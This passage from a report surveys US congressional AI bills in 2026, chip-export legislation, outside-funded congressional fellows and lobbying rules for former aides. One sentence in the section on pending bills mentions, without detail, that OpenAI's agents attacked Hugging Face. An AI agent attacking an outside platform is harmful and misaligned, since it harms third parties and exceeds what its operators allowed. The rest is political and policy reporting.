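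These positions leave room for a trade in which Congress preempts only the state rules it replaces. Committee staff write the details that determine how good the trade is, such as which state laws count as regulating model development and when those laws lose force.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on Energy and Commerce, proposed a version of that trade on 4 June 2026. Their "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act" was a 269-page discussion draft, released for comment before being introduced as a bill. The release came four days after a dozen aides, including senior counsels on the Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI, returned from an industry-funded trip to Austin. The draft would require large developers to undergo a third-party safety audit twice a year and, in return, would preempt state laws for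 three years.

Readers disagreed about how far the preemption reached. Shaw described it as barring states from enacting new AI regulations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* described it more narrowly, as covering state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* likewise found that states would largely keep their authority over deployment and consumer applications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but that its "sweeping" preemption made it harmful overall. The main technology trade association praised the draft, while Public Citizen, a watchdog group, objected that it would strip states of authority to respond to real harms.

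The sponsors took seven weeks to revise the draft. On 23 July they introduced the sections on frontier models as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's office wrote in *What They're Saying* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) that comments from outside groups had led the sponsors to narrow the preemption and sharpen the rules on auditing. Bullock now called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." The release collects endorsements, so it's a poor guide to how much opposition remained. But several endorsers had criticised the June draft, and their change of mind is better evidence that the revision mattered than praise from people who had liked the draft all along.

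The bill's text also gives some clues about how the drafters worked. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The thresholds and much of the phrasing match SB 53, the frontier AI law that California enacted in 2025. Although the federal bill was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules, borrowing this central definition from a state made sense because the largest developers were already working with it. The foot of each page shows a file name containing Obernolte's name, and a time of 10:56 a.m. on 22 July, the day before introduction. These marks help date the final text but don't identify who wrote it.

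An agency would still write much of the policy later. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and terms for licensing the independent organisations that check them. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

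### What was pending in December 2026

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Ten representatives, including Trahan, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, then urged House leaders to act after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their letter refers to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already reported (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). By this point the bills were waiting on House leaders, and more drafting by committee counsels couldn't speed them up.

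Senate negotiators were working on a different bargain. Their September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Separately, in October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a reported bill from John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar appeared far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push through their own bill after the election.

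Companies were also offering draft legislation. Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers, and Politico published a leaked copy in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Finished text may be useful to an aide who is short of time, but a company's draft contains its preferred definitions and exemptions.

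The three leading proposals at the start of December would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws, a large change from the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the House had passed 18 months earlier. The comparison below follows *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
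|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Main approach | Oversight without binding federal safety standards | A licence before each advanced model's release | Binding safety standards set by the government |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Revised bill, without Obernolte as a sponsor | Schiff announced its introduction on 3 December | Discussion draft |

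The MONITOR Act is closest to what Blumenthal and Hawley outlined in 2023. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI development. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

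It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Maloy, who represents Utah, emphasised in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the bill leaves room for her state to set its own safeguards. Beyer added that the sponsors were still taking advice on the text and working with the committees of jurisdiction. Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act.

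Unfinished bills will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Helms and Nouri are likely to have more control over the Senate text if Cantwell becomes chair and they stay on her staff.

### Chip exports and the China committee

The House created the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023 to investigate and make recommendations, not to advance bills. Axios (2024) named Landon Heid, a former State Department official, as the majority aide working on technology competition. It also named Adam Chan, a national security legal fellow, and Melodie Ha, who worked for the minority. The select committee was preparing to influence other committees.

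Staff on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party collect evidence as part of their work on chip exports. In April 2025 the committee published an investigation of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, which described the company's reported use of tens of thousands of Nvidia chips subject to US export restrictions. The committee's leaders also demanded information from Nvidia about its sales in Asia. A month later the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, were among the first cosponsors of the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to verify where their chips are and report any diversion. Members could cite the investigation to answer the objection that smuggling was hypothetical, though the timing doesn't prove that the investigators wrote the bill.

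The bill then went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved it on 26 March 2026. The committee's counsels had to turn concern about smuggling into duties that a company could meet and the Commerce Department could enforce.

Export controls can also pass as part of the defence bill. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his GAIN AI Act into the Senate's version. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to countries such as China. Aides to the two Armed Services committees assemble the defence bill, but party leaders and the committees responsible for export controls can block an outside provision from the final text. House leaders opposed the GAIN AI Act, and it was left out of the final bill that December. The law did include rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according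 to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Scalise's preemption plan failed in the same negotiations. Because the defence bill has to pass, party leaders have a reason to leave out anything that might delay it. In October 2026 three more export control bills were candidates for the next defence bill, Irwin reported.

Chipmakers' main arguments against tighter controls are that selling to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology and that a ban encourages them to build their own. Brody and Areas Munhoz report in *The political landscape for tech* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the case in person to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, often staying until lawmakers run out of questions. People at smaller chip companies told them that their companies often follow Nvidia's lead and let it take the criticism. The dependence argument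 is hard to test, because China is trying to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them.

The companies also say that they already prevent smuggling, and a criminal case in March 2026 gave them a good example. Nvidia had questioned a $170 million server order supposedly for a buyer in Thailand, sent its dealers to check on the buyer and stopped the sale. It raised concerns again when the same people tried another intermediary.

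The December 2026 hearings were much less helpful to Nvidia. Members of both parties questioned Huang about the diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company called Megaspeed, which he said he hadn't known about. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had really counted every chip Nvidia shipped there. A location check like the one in the Chip Security Act could help answer that question without relying on the seller's word. The Senate Banking Committee planned to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December.

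## Fellows paid from outside, and staff who leave for industry

Two of the four lead staff on the House task force report, Connie Hsueh and Dean Alderucci, have worked as fellows at the Science Committee. Fellows do much the same work as other aides, usually for a year or two, while an outside organisation pays them. This gives an office a specialist it couldn't otherwise afford, and it also lets donors with a stake in AI policy pay someone who may help write it.

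### Who selects, who pays and who decides

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, founded in 2022, places people who know about AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for the 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions and go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Successful applicants train part-time from January to March, mostly from home. They then approach the offices they would like to join, while Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews. Most choose among several offers.

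Horizon pays a standard fellow $130,000 a year and a senior fellow at least $190,000, plus a $17,000 stipend for benefits. The host office directs the fellow's work. Horizon has the most influence at the start, because offices can recruit fellows only from the people it has selected.

TechCongress, a nonprofit that sends technologists to Capitol Hill, works similarly. Its fellows arrived in January 2026 for three weeks of orientation, met congressional staff at a launch event and then interviewed with offices, according to TechCongress (2026). They write memos and letters, do research and help to staff hearings. Each fellow reports to a senior aide, such as a legislative director.

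### Ethics and disclosure rules

The House Ethics Committee tells members not to give fellows duties that directly or indirectly benefit their sponsor. The sponsor must be independent of the congressional office and willing to confirm its sponsorship in writing. Members and their aides can approve who works for them, but they can't raise money for a programme that places fellows in their own office.

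The rule on benefits works best when the sponsor is a company. A nonprofit like Horizon sells nothing and would gain little from an AI law, even if one of its donors strongly wanted the law to pass. The guidance is unclear on whether passing a law that a donor wants counts as a benefit to the sponsor.

The Senate requires more disclosure than the House. Rule 41 in the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress* requires supervisors to report anyone who works for them for more than four weeks on outside pay. The Project On Government Oversight notes that the report must identify who pays the fellow and how much, and that the House had no similar rule. Guidance from the Senate Ethics Committee (2021) says that offices file these forms when a fellow starts, every quarter and when the fellow leaves. An outsider can therefore look up who pays a fellow in Senator Mike Rounds's office,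 but the best source for a fellow in Representative Lori Trahan's office is usually the programme's own announcement.

### Horizon, TechCongress and AAAS compared

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run its fellowships since 1973, and most of its fellows go to federal agencies. Of the 148 fellows in the 2025–26 class, 38 were due to serve in Congress, including six in a special AI cohort, according to AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Horizon also divides its fellows among Congress, agencies and think tanks. Its 2025 cohort of 27 was its largest up to then, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which cites Horizon's annual review. All 15 fellows listed in TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* (2026) went to Congress.

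| | Horizon | TechCongress | AAAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent cohort | 27 fellows in 2025, only some of them in Congress | 15 fellows in 2026, all in Congress | 38 fellows in Congress in 2025–26, six of them in the AI cohort |
| Main funders | Good Ventures and donor-advised funds | Foundations, including Packard and Ford | AAAS, the Moore Foundation and scientific societies |
| Safeguards | Refuses donors who want particular policy outcomes | Takes no corporate money, and no funder provides more than 25% of the budget | Fellows must leave private-sector jobs and disclose possible conflicts |

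TechCongress has the strictest funding policy of the three. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, provided its first funding, but it no longer accepts corporate donations. The Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* lists two $450,000 grants, one in 2023 and one in 2026. TechCongress' *About Us* describes an equal split of placements between the parties in recent years. The 2026 placements come close, with eight fellows in Democratic offices, six in Republican offices and one at House Appropriations, for which the list gives no party.

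The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave $11.8 million. Another $17.4 million came through three organisations that manage donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show who recommended those gifts.

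AAAS puts more of the burden on the fellows. Its applicant agreement, *Step 7*, bars them from giving special consideration to anyone who contributes to their pay. Fellows who come from a company have to resign rather than take leave. That removes the incentive to please a current employer, but they could still go back to the company later.

### The Horizon controversy

Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023, a month after the first Insight Forum. Bordelon reported that Horizon had fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working with Schumer on AI. Another fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI and worked for Richard Blumenthal, who had just published his licensing framework with Josh Hawley. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Moskovitz and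 Tuna largely finance, had started the fellowship and set aside nearly $3 million for its first cohort. The grantmaker changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

Tim Stretton of POGO saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to companies that an AI law would regulate. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and an Open Philanthropy official sat on Anthropic's board. Stretton argued that fellows should not draft legislation on subjects where their backers could gain.

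Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the network would draw lawmakers' attention towards speculative dangers and away from bias, misinformation and threats to privacy. She also expected licensing to protect the few companies that could get a licence.

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said the organisation had played no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows. He added that rules for the most powerful models would cost the largest companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic investment into philanthropy.

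The Senate offices gave different answers:

- Heinrich's office said that its fellow always worked under senior aides.
- Young's office said that its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.
- Blumenthal's spokesperson said that he made his own decisions, but wouldn't say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan.
- Rounds's office didn't respond.

Bordelon documented the placements and the original funding well. Photographs from inside the September forum showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Rounds and Heinrich. But the forum was open to relevant staff, so their presence is weak evidence of what they did afterwards.

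The evidence that fellows were writing AI bills was weaker. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among their expected duties but did not connect any fellow to a bill. Bordelon did not identify a provision that a Horizon fellow had written. The companies did not agree on licensing either. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported it, while Jack Clark of Anthropic had said in June that it "looks like picking winners."

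Horizon says it doesn't screen for beliefs, but in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said it valued ideological diversity. An interest in these risks could affect who applied and which subjects they wanted to work on, even though it isn't a position on legislation.

Lazzaro's Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence." That overstates the secrecy of the placements, since Horizon published its fellows' biographies. The complaint is stronger for the money, because Zwetsloot didn't answer when Bordelon asked what share of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy.

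### Technology companies and the AAAS cohort

Two months later, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay fellows, having provided about 35 percent of the money for a new AAAS "rapid response cohort." Its six fellows worked for Heinrich, Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy, Mark Kelly and the Senate Banking Committee. Horizon had contributed $150,000.

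Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, proposed the cohort to the head of AAAS over dinner in July. He then asked friends at the companies for money, and the fellows reached the Senate in October. Mundie said he acted on his own initiative. AAAS said the companies could not influence which fellows it selected or where they went, and Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had no part in those choices.

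Stretton compared the arrangement to large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. The potential conflict of interest is more direct than in Horizon's case, because these companies would have to obey the laws in question. But Bordelon again did not show that a fellow had changed a bill. A spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, replied that Brown would always stand up to special interests. A Wyden aide defended fellowships as an "essential pathway" for recruiting experts, but said that better-funded offices would need fewer of them.

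AAAS kept the cohort but renamed it. For 2026–27 it is the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI, and AAAS has sought nominees from industry and other sectors, according to Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). AAAS named itself, the Moore Foundation and partner scientific societies among the sponsors of its 2025–26 class, but did not list the AI cohort's funders separately.

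### Later criticism of Horizon

By late 2025 critics were paying more attention to chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* pointed out that many effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI catastrophe is common, support strict controls on chips for China. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee described work "supporting export controls." Jim Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, and his office didn't say whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

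The profile is better evidence than most of what critics had in 2023, because it connects a named programme with a particular policy. But it doesn't show whether the fellow persuaded the committee or carried out what its members already wanted. Many Republicans with no connection to effective altruism favour controls on China for military reasons. The Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and Horizon said that host organisations entirely determined the fellows' work.

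This criticism is also hard to reconcile with the original one. The Examiner repeated Stretton's 2023 remark that the AI industry was placing its own people in Congress, but Nvidia and other chipmakers oppose tighter export controls. If Horizon fellows did strengthen the case for those controls, they helped a cause that some of Horizon's donors may support but that goes against the interests of a large part of the industry.

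### The trip to Austin

Companies can also reach aides by paying for their travel. In late May 2026 the ITI Institute flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin, Texas, for three days. The institute is a nonprofit arm of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. The aides went on tours and had dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung, Shaw reported. The group included senior counsels from House Energy and Commerce, an aide to Republican whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee.

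House travel rules generally limit an organisation that employs lobbyists to paying for a one-day event. A separate nonprofit without lobbyists can pay for a longer domestic trip if the Ethics Committee approves it in advance. This probably helps explain why a trade association would use an institute for a three-day visit.

Jay Obernolte and Trahan released their draft AI bill four days after the aides returned. The timing doesn't prove that the trip influenced the bill, because drafters must have written most of its 269 pages before anyone left for Austin. They could still have changed individual provisions in the last few days. The draft preempts state laws, as the trade association wanted, but it also requires safety audits, and the association preferred voluntary standards. Comparing the published draft with a version from mid-May would be a much better test, but the sponsors haven't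 released one.

### Where fellows and staff go next

Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress after working as legislative director for Representative Henry Waxman, told Bordelon in 2023 that two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay in Congress, but just under a third could. TechCongress has placed more than 130 fellows and counts 35 who became congressional staff, including five from the 2025 cohort. One of the five now covers AI and export controls for Senator Cynthia Lummis.

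Horizon says that more than 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government, but the figure doesn't show how many stayed in Congress. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Bordelon that short fellowships don't solve the shortage of expertise, because people leave soon after learning the job. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) quotes Zwetsloot making a similar point, that government needs this expertise permanently and in-house.

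Permanent staff leave too, and groups on opposite sides of the AI debate have hired them:

- Mike Kuiken, who left Schumer's office in May 2024, later joined an Anthropic advisory council.
- Meghan Dorn, who had worked for Senator Lindsey Graham, was lobbying for OpenAI by the end of 2024.
- Doug Calidas, a former chief of staff to Amy Klobuchar, went on to lead government affairs at Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for stronger AI rules.
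- Josh Vlasto, once Schumer's press secretary, helped to launch Leading the Future in August 2025. This political action committee supports candidates whom the AI industry favours.

These jobs range from lobbying, which involves regular contact with senators, to sitting on an advisory council, which may involve none. Vlasto had left Schumer's office long before it worked on AI, so his campaign experience was probably more useful to the industry than his knowledge of AI bills. People also move the other way, as Lauren O'Brien did when she became an aide to Young after working at Akin Gump.

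### Lobbying restrictions on former staff

Federal law restricts senior aides for a year after they leave. It applies to those who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary for 60 days or more in their final year. With members paid $174,000, the threshold is $130,500. The people an aide can't lobby depend on the aide's old job:

| Former job | Off limits for one year |
|---|---|
| Senior Senate aide | All senators and Senate staff |
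| Senior aide to a House member | That member and the member's staff |
| Senior House committee aide | The committee's members and staff |
| Senior House leadership aide | House leaders and their staff |

Under House rules, a legislative director who helped write a representative's AI bill could take a job with an AI company and call the Energy and Commerce counsels about that bill the next day. Senate rules add a limit for lower-paid aides, who can't lobby their old senator or committee for a year if they become registered lobbyists.

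The law covers direct contact intended to influence official action, so during the restricted year a former aide can still advise colleagues on which senator to approach and what wording to propose, as long as someone else makes the contact. Senior aides must also notify their chamber's ethics committee within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job. This requirement matters most for a counsel who is discussing a job with a company while working on a bill that would affect that company.

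### Whether these moves spread expertise or distort policy

Defenders of movement between Congress and outside employers argue that it spreads knowledge in both directions. Someone who has worked at an AI company knows which safety tests are practical and may be harder for its lobbyists to mislead. Zwetsloot said some former employees were quite critical of the companies they had left. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, notes that less than one percent of people who earn AI doctorates enter government. A strict ban on outside money or industry experience would leave many offices without a specialist.

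Former aides can also help outside groups. Someone who has negotiated a bill can tell a safety campaign which committee has jurisdiction and what a counsel needs to see before changing a definition. A small advocacy group may gain more from one such person than a company that already employs dozens of lobbyists would.

But employers also pay for access. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by about 24 percent. They still knew how Congress works, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. The study predates the current AI debate, but AI companies have the same reason to value a former aide's contacts. The prospect of such a job could also make an aide less willing to offend a future employer,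 which would be much harder to detect than a change in revenue.

A senior Republican counsel who leaves a House committee when Democrats take over in January 2027 will be barred from lobbying that committee until January 2028, halfway through the new Congress.
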